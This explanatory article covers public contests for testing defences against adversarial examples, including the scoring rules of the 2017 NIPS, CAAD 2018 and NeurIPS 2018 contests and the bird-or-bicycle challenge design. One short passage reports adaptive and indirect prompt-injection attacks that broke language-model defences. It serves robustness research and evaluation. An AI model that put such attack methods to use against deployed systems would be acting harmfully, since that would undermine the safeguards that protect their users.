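# Public contests for testing defences against unrestricted adversarial examples

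## What does a robustness test miss when its inputs are drawn independently?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker chooses in order to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Since about 2013, researchers have been able to make them almost at will for image-recognition systems. They have also proposed dozens of defences, many of which other researchers soon broke. This led to public contests in which some teams enter defended models, other teams try to fool them, and the organisers rank or pay both. The first contests, in 2017 and 2018, dealt mainly with small changes to images. In 2018 a group mostly at Google proposed one in which attackers could send any clear picture of a bird or a bicycle. In 2025 and 2026 organisers ran contests in which attackers targeted language models and the software agents that run on them.

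The value of a contest result depends on what the attackers were free to do. Standard model tests give attackers surprisingly little freedom.

### The i.i.d. assumptions, and how an attacker breaks them

The simplest target is a classifier, a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its builders train it on labelled examples and then test it on labelled examples that were not used in training. This relies on the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumptions. As Goodfellow explained in the lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), "identically distributed" means that all the training and test examples come from the same source, and "independent" means that each is drawn without regard to the others. When both assumptions hold, the test score predicts how the classifier will perform on new inputs, so one that mislabels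 2% of its test photographs will mislabel about 2% of new ones.

An attacker has no reason to keep inputs independent or identically distributed. He can break the second condition by sending inputs that the ordinary source would rarely or never produce. The best-known way is to shift the pixels of a normal photograph slightly, in a pattern computed from the model itself. In a cruder example, Goodfellow photographed an apple inside a mesh bag, and a leading vision model tagged it only as "material". He counts the picture as an adversarial example, although he altered no pixels, because he went looking for a setting that would fool the model. An unrestricted adversarial example, in this broader sense, can be any valid input, not only a slightly changed copy of a known one.

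Breaking "independent" takes even less skill. The attacker looks for one input that the model gets wrong, then sends it again every time.

Most research has nevertheless kept attackers under a perturbation limit, a cap on how far the attacked input may differ from the original, usually set for each pixel. Researchers use the limit more because it simplifies scoring than because it is realistic. Scoring an answer requires knowing the right one, and paying people to label every image an attacker invents is slow and expensive. If a photograph shows a cat and no pixel changes by more than, say, 16 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the altered photograph still shows a cat, so the experimenter can reuse the original label. Goodfellow called this a toy game, good for basic research because it is clear and hard. He also thought that people often mistook the limit for a claim about what the eye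 can notice.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's code and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, while a black-box attacker sees at most its outputs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a report on a 2017 contest, distinguishes black-box attackers who can probe the model with their own inputs from those who cannot. Even attackers who cannot probe the model can train one of their own and look for inputs that fool it, since inputs that fool one model often fool another.

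A model may also abstain, meaning that it declines to answer on a particular input. Its coverage is the share of ordinary inputs that it does answer. A model that always abstains never errs but is useless, so a contest that permits abstention has to require some coverage. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a bird-or-bicycle contest that required 80% coverage. The contest counted only confident mistakes against a defence, which are wrong answers on images that all the human judges label the same way.

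### Three error rates

Write $f(x)$ for the label that the model gives to input $x$, $y$ for the true label, and $p$ for the source of ordinary inputs. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Ordinary test error is then an average over random inputs:

$$E_{\text{test}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]$$

Average-case attack error keeps the random starting input but lets the attacker make the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $S$, for instance all changes that move no pixel by more than a given amount. The literature sometimes calls it "expectimax", because it takes an expectation over starting points and a maximum over changes:

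$$E_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,\max_{\delta\in S}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x+\delta)\neq y]$$

True worst-case error lets the attacker pick the starting input as well, from the set $V$ of all valid inputs with their true labels:

$$E_{\text{worst}} = \max_{(x,y)\in V}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]$$

(For a model that may abstain, replace "$f(x)\neq y$" with "$f(x)$ is neither $y$ nor an abstention".)

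Test error and average-case attack error are fractions, while true worst-case error is 1 if the model fails on any permitted input and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model withstands every permitted change on 9,999 of 10,000 test photographs and fails on the last one. Its average-case attack error is 0.01%, which would be an excellent result, but its true worst-case error is 1. People in the field often say "worst-case" robustness when they mean the average-case figure, and the difference between the two causes much of the trouble in this subject.

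Published values of the average-case figure may also understate a model's error. Experimenters cannot try every permitted change, so they run a search and report the errors they find. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a poor search makes the model look better than it is, and that computing the exact value is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known. If the reported attack error is 30%, the true value is therefore at least 30% and may be higher.

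### One mistake, sent many times

Gilmer and colleagues proposed testing any claim of robustness by checking whether an attacker could succeed just by feeding in unmodified test inputs until the model errs. Every defence they surveyed had some test error, so all were vulnerable to this attack. Many were more vulnerable than an undefended model, because the training that protected them against small changes had raised their error on unchanged inputs.

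Add repetition and the attack becomes severe. The literature calls it the "test set attack"; "repeated-mistake attack" describes it better. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, worked an example on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes with 10,000 test images. Take a classifier with error rate $r = 0.02$, and let the attacker send $m = 10{,}000$ inputs. On average he needs $1/r = 50$ tries to find a mistake. He sends that mistake for the remaining 9,950 turns, and the total error comes to about 99.5%. Goodfellow's general formula for the error rate under attack is

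$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}.$$

For any $r$ above zero this tends to 1 as $m$ grows. A better classifier only delays the outcome.

The formula is an approximation, though, and it fails just where a defender would most like to use it. It replaces a random waiting time with its mean. That does no harm while $1/r$ is small beside $m$. When the two are close, the attacker sometimes finds a mistake early and does thousands of turns of damage, and sometimes finds none. The damage can never be less than zero, but the formula lets a very late discovery count as negative damage and cancel an early one. The exact expectation is not hard to get. The attacker's $i$-th input causes an error if a mistake has turned up anywhere in the first $i$ draws, which has probability $1-(1-r)^i$. Averaging over all $m$ inputs gives

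$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = 1 - \frac{(1-r)\left(1-(1-r)^m\right)}{rm}.$$

For $m = 10{,}000$ the two compare as follows.

| Error rate $r$ | Mean tries to first mistake | Goodfellow's formula | Exact expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 99.50% | 99.51% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0% | 36.8% |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | −900% | 4.8% |

Goodfellow says that holding the error under attack to 5% would take an $r$ of roughly 0.0001. His formula gives that figure, but the exact expected error at that rate is more than a third. The defender needs an $r$ of about 0.00001, or one mistake in 100,000 ordinary inputs. Even then, the 5% average is misleading, because in about nine runs out of ten the attacker finds no mistake in his 10,000 tries, while in the remaining run the defence fails on about half the tries, on average.

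So the correction strengthens Goodfellow's case. He also argues that for many tasks even the best possible classifier must have an error rate above 0.0001, presumably because some inputs are ambiguous, and that no fixed classifier could then be reasonably secure. This argument is weaker for a contest that discards every image on which the judges disagree, because the best possible error rate might then be zero. Whether anyone can reach that rate is an open question.

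A white-box attacker can search his own copy of the model for a mistake before the real attack, so that every input he then submits succeeds. An attacker who needs one particular wrong label will need more tries. As a rough guide, Goodfellow suggests dividing $r$ by the number of labels, so with ten labels the attacker would need about 500 tries instead of 50.

Whether anyone can run the attack in practice depends mostly on what happens to the attacker when a try fails. Goodfellow contrasts two cases. A man who wears specially patterned glasses to get past a face-recognition gate risks arrest each time it rejects him, so he cannot keep testing it for long (unless he can buy the same system and practise at home). Someone who wants to get a fake photograph past a detector can keep uploading candidates from anonymous accounts. Even a detector with 99% accuracy gives little protection against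 him, because he needs only one photograph to pass and can then spread it everywhere as one the detector accepted.

### What real attackers are free to do

The repeated-mistake attack shows that a perturbation limit can be beside the point. Gilmer and colleagues asked the more general question of which limits real attackers face, and sorted the possibilities by what the attacker may send:

- *Indistinguishable perturbation.* The attacker gets a random input and may change it only in ways that no person could detect.
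- *Content-preserving perturbation.* He gets a random input and may change it as he likes, provided the content survives. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to escape automatic detection, and his viewers will put up with it.
- *Non-suspicious input.* He may send anything that would seem real to a person. A banned visitor in disguise has to get past the cameras while guards look on.
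- *Content-constrained input.* He may send anything that carries a certain payload. Spam has to deliver its advertisement, and malware has to run.
- *Unconstrained input.* He may send anything whatever, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that checks its owner's face.

Well over fifty papers on defences had used rules closest to the indistinguishable kind, with a random starting image and a small perturbation limit. This was the only kind for which Gilmer and colleagues could find no convincing real case. The most common example in such papers was a stop sign, subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. But an attacker can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning, works every time, and already happens. An image contest that accepts any unmistakable bird or bicycle most resembles the spam case, because the picture must carry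 its content and the attacker is otherwise free.

A defence against small changes to an image may give little protection against large ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the strongest defence then known for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Aleksander Madry and colleagues had built it, and nobody had broken it within its own perturbation limit. Gilmer's team left each digit and its immediate surroundings alone and changed only the background pixels, by any amount. Accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of 6 queries to cause an error and no access to the model's weights. This is one defence on a very simple task, and its designers never promised protection beyond the limit.

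They admit that their scenarios are sketches, and they do not claim to understand every system they mention. They also accept that small changes may be worth studying for reasons other than security.

### Counting the images near a test image

Brown and colleagues tried to put a number on how much a perturbation limit leaves out. They took images of 229 by 229 pixels, with 256 possible values for each pixel, which makes $256^{229^2}$ possible images. A limit of 16 steps either way leaves about 32 values per pixel, so at most $32^{229^2}$ images lie near any given test image. ImageNet, the large photograph collection they had in mind, had 40,152 test images in its 2014 edition. The share of all possible images that lie near at least one of them is then at most

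$$\frac{40{,}152\times 32^{229^2}}{256^{229^2}} = 40{,}152\times 8^{-52{,}441}.$$

They print the result as about 1 in $10^{4494}$, but the formula gives about 1 in $10^{47354}$. The count also treats each pixel as a single number, while a pixel in a colour image has three, so the share for colour images is even smaller.

The slip hardly matters, because neither figure is good evidence about security. Nearly all possible images are noise. An image whose pixels are chosen at random looks like static on an untuned television. No judge would call it a bird or a bicycle, so an attacker could not enter it in a contest. The relevant quantity is the share of *recognisable* images that lie near a test image. That share is surely small, since two photographs of the same bird taken a second apart can differ by more than the limit, but the count does not measure it.

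Gilmer and colleagues thought that a classifier which errs over a larger volume of inputs should, if anything, be easier to attack. Goodfellow, one of the coauthors, disagreed in a separate subsection of the same paper. He wrote that, for security, it matters more whether errors are easy to find and repeat, and whether many models share them. His example was the fast gradient sign method, an early attack that takes one computed step away from the original photograph. The points it reaches have zero volume, yet an undefended model gets most of them wrong. Goodfellow seems to be right, because attackers do not sample images at random, and a small region they know how to reach is more useful to them than a vast region they can't find.

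### Why not let the defenders test themselves?

If attackers may send anything, no list of attacks prepared in advance can represent them. Brown and colleagues showed this with a joke defence, a few lines of code that add a little random noise to the image and round the model's output to a flat yes or no. It stopped both of the pixel-changing attacks they had chosen for their warm-up round, but made the model no better at telling birds from bicycles. Those attacks were chosen before anyone saw the defence. An adaptive attack, designed against this particular defence, would bypass it.

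Researchers who propose a defence can attack it adaptively themselves, and the better ones do, but their record is poor. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradient, which attackers use to decide how to change each pixel, without removing the model's mistakes. The three researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly, under the rules each defence's designers had set. They also noted that an attacker has to find only one way in, whereas a defender has to show that none exists.

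The case of adversarial logit pairing suggests that even experts can stop an attack too early when testing a defence. Two of the method's inventors, Kurakin and Goodfellow, had helped to organise the 2017 contest. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained a model to give similar internal scores to a clean image and its attacked copy. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under white-box attack, up from a previous best of 1.5%, but their attacks took at most 10 steps. In June Goodfellow presented the method in a lecture as the state of the art. In July Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran a standard attack for up to 1,000 steps under the same perturbation limit, and accuracy dropped to 0.6%. The inventors accepted the result but said that their own figures came from different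 models, which they had not released, so the two numbers may not describe the same networks.

Later researchers learned from this and routinely ran adaptive tests, but the problem remained. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had all attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. They concluded that this kind of attack can't be automated and that a person has to study each defence, which is a fairly direct argument for bringing in more people.

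The same pattern has appeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes attacks, some by humans and some by other language models, that broke 12 well-known defences fully or substantially. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports Google's own tests of Gemini 2.0 against instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. Adaptive attacks did as well as fixed ones or better in 16 of 24 pairings of attack and defence. The fixed attack did better in the other 8, so even a well-resourced developer's adaptive attack may be weaker than existing attacks. In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still described the field as a persistent cycle of proposals and breaks.

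In their report on the 2017 contest, Kurakin and colleagues argued that a contest is weaker evidence than a proof but imitates a real attack much better than a proposer's own evaluation. A researcher who tests his own defence cannot easily tell whether it works or has merely not been tested against the right attack. A mathematical proof would settle the matter, but it is hard to prove things about deep neural networks. In a contest, independent teams build the attacks and both sides want to win, whereas a researcher attacking his own defence is unlikely to want the attack to succeed as much.

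## How did the first public attack-and-defence contests score their entries?

Three contests in 2017 and 2018 set image classifiers against attacks written by other teams. Attackers made small changes to photographs supplied by the organisers, so none of the contests dealt with unrestricted adversarial examples. The contests used quite different rules for combining thousands of individual results into one score, and a defence can score well under one rule but badly under another.

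### The 2017 contest

Google Brain ran the first contest for the 2017 NIPS conference, a large machine-learning meeting now called NeurIPS. Teams could enter a defence, a non-targeted attack (any wrong label will do) or a targeted attack (the model must give one particular wrong label). They submitted programs, which the organisers ran. The attacks were black-box and could not query the defences. As Kurakin and colleagues describe it, the final round went like this:

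1. The organisers collected 5,000 photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset and kept them secret. An existing classifier proposed the labels and people checked them.
2. They split the photographs into batches of 100 and drew a perturbation limit for each batch at random: 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps per pixel.
3. Every attack altered every photograph, with 500 seconds for each batch. If an attack went over the limit, the organisers' software pulled the image back inside it.
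4. Every defence labelled every altered photograph and got one point for each correct answer.

Write $x_k$ for the $k$-th of $N$ photographs, $y_k$ for its true label, $a(x_k)$ for the version that attack $a$ makes of it, and $d(\cdot)$ for the label that defence $d$ gives. If $A$ is the set of attacks and $|A|$ their number, the defence's score is

$$\text{Average}(d)=\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[d(a(x_k))=y_k].$$

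The organisers scored non-targeted attacks the same way in reverse, by the share of wrong answers over all defences and photographs:

$$\text{Attack}(a)=\frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d\in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[d(a(x_k))\neq y_k],$$

where $D$ is the set of defences. A targeted attack got a point only when the defence gave the target label. The organisers left out of $A$ and $D$ any program that crashed or ran out of time on some inputs, so nobody gained by making an opponent crash.

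After the contest they also computed a worst-case score, which played no part in the ranking. It is the defence's accuracy against whichever single attack hurt it most:

$$\text{Worst}(d)=\frac{1}{N}\min_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[d(a(x_k))=y_k].$$

An invented example shows how far the two scores can disagree. Suppose that two defences, P and Q, face three attacks on 100 photographs.

| Correct answers out of 100 | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Worst case |
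|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence P | 99 | 97 | 20 | 72 | 20 |
| Defence Q | 65 | 60 | 55 | 60 | 55 |

P scores higher on average but much lower in the worst case. An attacker who can choose his method would use attack 3 every time, so the average is a poor guide to how P would do against him.

With more attacks, a single failure affects the average even less. The published point totals imply that 145 of the 156 submitted attacks counted, so one attack could move a defence's score by at most 0.7 percentage points. The winner finished 3.0 points ahead, so it could have failed on every photograph from four more attacks and still come first. Many of the attacks were also weak, particularly the targeted ones, and the average counted them the same as the strong ones.

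In the actual results the two scores disagreed about as sharply as in the invented table:

| Rank | Defence | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

Moraes's defence had the best worst-case score of all 107 defences, 53.6%, but came 24th. No single attack pushed its accuracy below that figure, though the share of photographs it classified correctly under every attack could be much smaller.

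The baseline in the last row is a classifier trained by *ensemble adversarial training*, which uses adversarial examples made against several other, fixed models. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), this model led the first practice round with 95.3%. Its developers then published it, so anyone could compute attacks directly against it. By the final its score had dropped to 77.3%, and one attack reduced it to 1.9%. Publication explains only part of the drop, because the other attacks had also improved and the final used new photographs.

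Most of the final defences nevertheless built on this published model. Moraes randomly altered each image before passing it to the model, and the runner-up, iyswim, randomly resized and padded images. Attackers could study the published model but could not inspect the random step a team had added before it.

### The winning denoiser and its defeat

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won the defence track and both attack tracks. Its defence was a denoiser, a neural network meant to remove the attacker's changes before an ordinary classifier receives the image. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) report that their first denoiser, trained in the obvious way to restore each pixel's original value, did not work. Against changes of up to 16 steps, it removed more than half of the total difference, but the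 classifier got only 13.8% of the images right, compared with 14.4% without a denoiser. The classifier's later layers had amplified the small changes that remained.

So they compared the classifier's responses instead of the pixels. Let $x$ be the original photograph, $\hat x$ the cleaned version, and $f_l$ the output of a layer $l$ near the end of the classifier. They trained the denoiser to minimise

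$$L=\lVert f_l(\hat x)-f_l(x)\rVert_1,$$

the total absolute difference between the two sets of responses. The training images came from attacks that they had run in advance on a few standard classifiers.

They tested the result with what they called white-box attacks, which had full knowledge of the classifier but none of the denoiser. They concede in a footnote that such attacks are properly called "oblivious". Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, replied that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place, and they gave their attack access to both parts. Because the denoiser is also a neural network, the attacker can compute how each pixel affects the final answer through both. A standard attack then worked without modification. At a limit of 4 steps, the smallest used in the contest, it reduced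 accuracy to 0%, and when aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label, it succeeded every time.

The contest still correctly measured how well the denoiser did against attackers who could not see or query it. It is less clear whether the denoiser was safe even against those attackers. Athalye and Carlini observed that, in their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones too. The denoiser's 11.8% result in the contest and a later test under a successor contest's rules also suggest that it was not safe.

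### CAAD 2018

The Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) of 2018 was again black-box, but its organisers raised the perturbation limit to 32 steps and scored defences much more strictly. A photograph counted as correct only if the defence labelled every attacked version of it correctly. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, whose method won, call this the "all-or-nothing" criterion. In the notation used above,

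$$\text{All-or-nothing}(d)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\min_{a\in A}\mathbb{1}[d(a(x_k))=y_k].$$

The 2017 worst-case score summed over the photographs for each attack and then took the minimum. The all-or-nothing score takes the minimum for each photograph before summing, so a photograph counts only if the defence withstands every attack on it. Average-case attack error works the same way, except that it covers every permitted change, while CAAD could try only the submitted attacks. The all-or-nothing score can never be higher than the worst-case score, and it may be far lower. In the invented table, P must score between 16 and 20, but Q could score anything from 0 to 55, depending on whether the three attacks fool it on the same photographs or on different ones. We therefore cannot tell from the table which defence would score higher.

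In CAAD, 48 attacks counted towards the scores. Of more than 20 defences, the winner scored 50.6% and the runner-up 40.8%. All the others scored below 10%, and many scored below 1%.

Xie and colleagues also tested the 2017 denoiser against the five best attacks from that year, using the all-or-nothing rule. It scored 0.04%, or 13.4% without the two most damaging attacks. Both the scoring rule and the limit on changes made this test harsher than the 2017 contest. The limit was CAAD's 32 steps, twice the largest change the denoiser had trained on. But the attacks were black-box and already existed when the denoiser won.

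The CAAD winner also removed noise, but inside the classifier. Its training seems to have contributed more to its success than the denoising did. In Xie and colleagues' own comparison against the five 2017 attacks, a network with no denoising parts scored 43.1%, and adding them throughout raised this to 49.5%. At every training step they attacked the current network and trained it on the results, whereas the 2017 denoiser had learned from attacks prepared beforehand. The winning entry also partly withstood white-box attack. At a limit of 16 steps, it kept 56.0% accuracy after 10 rounds of attack and 40.4% after 100. However, the defence reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, which fell from about 79% to 65% for a similar network.

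### The Adversarial Vision Challenge

The third contest, held for NeurIPS 2018, let attackers query the defences. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) set out the plan in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*. They considered the 2017 contest too easy on defenders, because an attack that cannot query a model has to rely on changes that fool models in general. In their contest, an attack could send a model up to 1,000 images it had generated for each test photograph. It received only the model's label for each image, without the weights or confidence scores.

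They also dropped the perturbation limit and made the size of the change the score. The size was the $L_2$ distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. For a model $m$ and a photograph $s$, write $\hat s_a(s,m)$ for the altered photograph with which attack $a$ fools the model. The organisers took the smallest successful change that any of the five best attacks, $A_5$, had found, and then the median over all photographs:

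$$\text{ModelScore}(m)=\operatorname{median}_{s}\;\min_{a\in A_5}\lVert s-\hat s_a(s,m)\rVert_2 .$$

Higher scores were better for models. An attack's score was its median distance over all photographs and the five best models, and lower was better. If an attack failed to fool a model, the organisers replaced its answer with a plain grey image, which usually gave a very large distance.

Every two weeks the organisers reselected the top five models and top five attacks by elimination. They ran all models against all attacks on 10 photographs, dropped the weaker half on each side, ran the rest on 20, and continued until ten models and ten attacks remained. They tested these against each other on 200 secret photographs. Until the next round, all entries were scored against the best five on the opposing side. Teams could submit once a day, so both sides had time to adapt. The final used 500 photographs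 that had not appeared in any earlier round.

Brendel and colleagues chose the median so that outliers would not distort the scores. This is an odd choice for a security test, since attackers look for outliers. Suppose that fooling one model takes changes of size 0, 0, 9, 10 and 11 on five photographs, and fooling another takes 6, 7, 8, 8 and 8. The first model scores higher, with a median of 9 against 8, although it gets two of the five photographs wrong with no changes at all. The top-five rule also hid some failures. An attack that worked very well against one model but poorly against the leading five models would not rank among the top five attacks, so it would not count against the model it could beat.

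The winning method appears in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which reports about 2,000 submissions and a lead of 11.41% over the runner-up. That figure compares mean distances, although the contest ranked by the median. The strength of the attacks is also uncertain. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, came second among the targeted attacks with a method that starts from a picture of the target class and moves towards the original photograph in small steps, keeping the wrong label throughout. As a dummy entry in the untargeted track, they submitted a much cruder attack that added random noise to the photograph and reduced the amount each time the model erred. The median distance was 11.15 with ordinary noise, independent for each pixel, and 4.28 with smooth, cloudy noise, which was enough for a place in the top ten. If near-random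 guessing could do so well, better attackers could probably have found much smaller changes that fooled the leading models.

### No memory, no randomness, one image at a time

Brendel and colleagues required each model to be deterministic (always giving the same answer to the same input), to be stateless (keeping no record of earlier inputs), and to handle one image at a time. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* lists all three restrictions among the posted rules.

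The organisers said the last two were meant to stop a model from memorising the original photographs and then recognising the attacked copies. Attacks often begin by sending the untouched photograph, or something close to it, so a model with a memory could easily store its answer and repeat it for anything similar that arrived later. This would raise its score without making it any better at recognising objects. The organisers therefore checked that a model's answers did not depend on what it had seen before.

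But the ban also covered methods that a real operator might want to use. An attacker searching for a small change that works sends hundreds of nearly identical images in a row. A service that kept a log could detect them and block the sender or return misleading answers, but a model that processes each image in isolation cannot. The rules therefore excluded dynamic defences, whether or not they would have worked. Models also could not abstain without penalty, because any valid image that a model failed to label counted as a success for the attacker.

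The Adversarial Vision Challenge required models to be deterministic, which would have barred the 2017 runner-up's random resizing and padding and, it seems, Moraes's defence as well. The rule has a good practical reason. If a model answers at random, an attacker may fool it once by luck, and "the smallest successful change" no longer has a clear meaning. Athalye and Carlini faced this problem with Pixel Deflection, a defence that replaces random pixels with their neighbours. They counted an attack as successful only if it worked 9 times out of 10, and it still succeeded on 97% of images. With deterministic models, the challenge needed no such threshold. Its rules did permit noise that stayed the same from one query to the next, and one of the organisers' baseline models used it.

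A model that satisfies all three rules is the ideal target for a repeated-mistake attack, but none of the contests gave attackers credit for sending the same image again.

### Attackers outside the rules

In all three contests, the organisers chose the starting photographs, so attackers could not search for ones that a model already got wrong. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that the 2017 organisers deliberately chose easy ones, and the model it describes labelled 97.9% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

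Attackers also could not gain by making large changes. The 2017 contest and CAAD limited how much attackers could change an image. The Adversarial Vision Challenge set no limit, but an attacker who turned a dog upside down or put it against a strange background would have scored very badly, even if the picture still clearly showed a dog.

The contests differed more in what attackers knew about the defences. In 2017, attackers could not query a finished defence or see inside it, except for the parts that teams had taken from published models. The Adversarial Vision Challenge allowed attackers 1,000 queries but kept the weights hidden during the contest. Athalye and Carlini had needed the weights to reduce the denoiser's accuracy to 0%.

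Organisers could have handed over the weights without changing how they scored entries. Accepting large changes or new photographs would have been much harder, because the scoring software reused the original labels and nobody looked at the attacked images. The scoring depended so little on content that the plain grey image used in place of a failed attack counted as a misclassified picture of a dog or bus, scored as very far from the original.

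## How was the bird-or-bicycle contest designed, and what became of it?

In September 2018, Brown and colleagues published a plan for the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge, which would use human reviewers instead of automatic scoring. Attackers could submit any picture that plainly showed a bird or a bicycle, and the reviewers would check that each picture did. A defence would lose if it confidently mistook even one bird for a bicycle or vice versa in these pictures.

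The organisers planned two phases. In the warm-up, teams would submit only defences, and the organisers would test them with attacks they chose. Attackers would join for the main phase, which carried the prizes. The warm-up lasted more than a year and produced a perfect score, but there is no sign that the main phase opened.

### No confident mistakes

A classifier usually gives a confidence along with its label, but Brown and colleagues argued that acting only on confident answers would not keep an operator safe, because classifiers are often highly confident when they are badly wrong. They gave the example of a home assistant that seems to hear its owner ask it to send someone a private message. The assistant can ask the owner to confirm the name if its confidence is low, but if it is highly confident in the wrong name, the message goes to the wrong person. They cited a news story from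 that May about an Amazon Echo that had sent out a recording of a couple's conversation.

The contest aimed to produce a classifier that never makes a confident mistake, whatever image it is shown. Such a classifier would be safe from accidents as well as attacks. Each model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and its true worst-case error had to be 0 across all images that human judges label unanimously. Nobody can list those images, so no contest can compute that error. The main phase would have relied on whatever images the attackers found. Submitting a successful image twice would have gained them nothing, because one was enough to break the defence.

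Models at the time still failed on subtly changed photographs, and Brown and colleagues knew that a defence that withstood those changes might still fail on a slightly rotated picture. They did not think these difficulties justified giving up, and hoped that a very easy task and an open contest would make the problem manageable. They conceded in a footnote that the goal might be achievable only where the right answer is never in doubt.

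### Why birds and bicycles?

The organisers wanted a task in which people could reliably label any image, existing models could already reach perfect accuracy on ordinary test images, and nobody could succeed without machine learning. If the task were to reverse a string of letters, for example, a few lines of ordinary code would do it perfectly. The organisers would then have to require entries to use machine learning, and they expected that the best entries would be borderline cases under whatever definition of it they chose.

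Telling birds from bicycles is about as easy as image recognition gets. The two look nothing alike, so a model that confuses them has clearly made a mistake. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, including many dog breeds, some mistakes are hard even for people to spot.

In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) explained that the organisers would also discard any image that people found ambiguous or not obvious, to make the contest as easy as possible for defenders. Their examples were a bird riding a bicycle, an aerial view of a park, and random noise. A model therefore never had to recognise that a picture showed neither object, and could confidently call the park a bicycle without penalty.

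Attackers could use any technique. Brown and Olsson suggested taking new photographs, rendering birds with 3D software, combining pictures in an image editor, or producing new ones with a generative model.

For training and testing, the organisers collected pictures from OpenImages, a large public collection, asked several people to label each one, and kept only those on which everyone agreed. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* reports that the dataset had 30,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels. Brown and colleagues meant the question "is this plainly a bird or a bicycle?" to have an answer for any image, and attackers could use images from anywhere, not just from this dataset.

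Failure on such an easy task is stronger evidence against a defence than failure on a task with a thousand similar classes, which may be hard to tell apart anyway. A defence that can't protect a classifier choosing between birds and bicycles is unlikely to protect one with a harder task.

### What a defence had to do to enter

Anyone could submit a defence to the main phase at any time, and the organisers would publish it by the end of the following week if it met these conditions:

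- It answered correctly on 80% of a private set of clean bird and bicycle pictures.
- It withstood every adversarial image that attackers had already submitted.
- Its code was readable and used one of four common toolkits. A review board could refuse code that was deliberately obscure or very hard to reproduce.
- It ran in a standard software container and processed at least one image a minute on a P100, a data-centre graphics card of the time.

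An ordinary classifier labels many images a second on such a card, so the speed requirement let a defender use hundreds of times the usual computation on each picture.

The organisers would publish the model's inference code, training code and trained weights, so that no defence could succeed through secrecy, as the 2017 denoiser partly had. Brown and colleagues wanted a model that makes no confident mistakes, rather than one whose mistakes are merely hard to find.

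The second condition made the test harder as the contest went on. The organisers would collect and publish the attack images each Friday, and later defences would have to withstand the whole collection. This would save everyone from wasting time on a defence that old images could already break. Passing would not show much about a defence, though, because a defender could download the published images and program the model to abstain on exactly those. Attackers would see the trick in the code and could get round it by altering an old image slightly.

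Brown and colleagues worded the 80% rule in two ways. In the body of the paper they asked for 80% accuracy on the private set, but in the appendix they asked for perfect accuracy on 80% of it and said that a model could abstain on at most 20%. A model that labels 850 of 1,000 private pictures correctly, gets 50 wrong and abstains on 100 has an accuracy of 85%, so it meets the first version. On the most natural reading of the second, it passes only if its 800 most confident answers are all correct.

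The difference would probably have mattered little in practice. This model gets one in 18 ordinary pictures wrong. An attacker with a copy of it could test it on photographs of birds and bicycles, expect a mistake after about 18 tries, and submit that picture to the contest. Any defence that needed the looser rule to qualify would have been eliminated within days.

Because the set of clean pictures was private, defenders could not simply build a model that answered on those pictures and abstained on everything else. A team might still have learned something about the set by submitting many slightly different entries and watching which ones passed. The organisers therefore reserved the right to run extra tests, and cited a Baidu team barred from an earlier AI competition in 2015.

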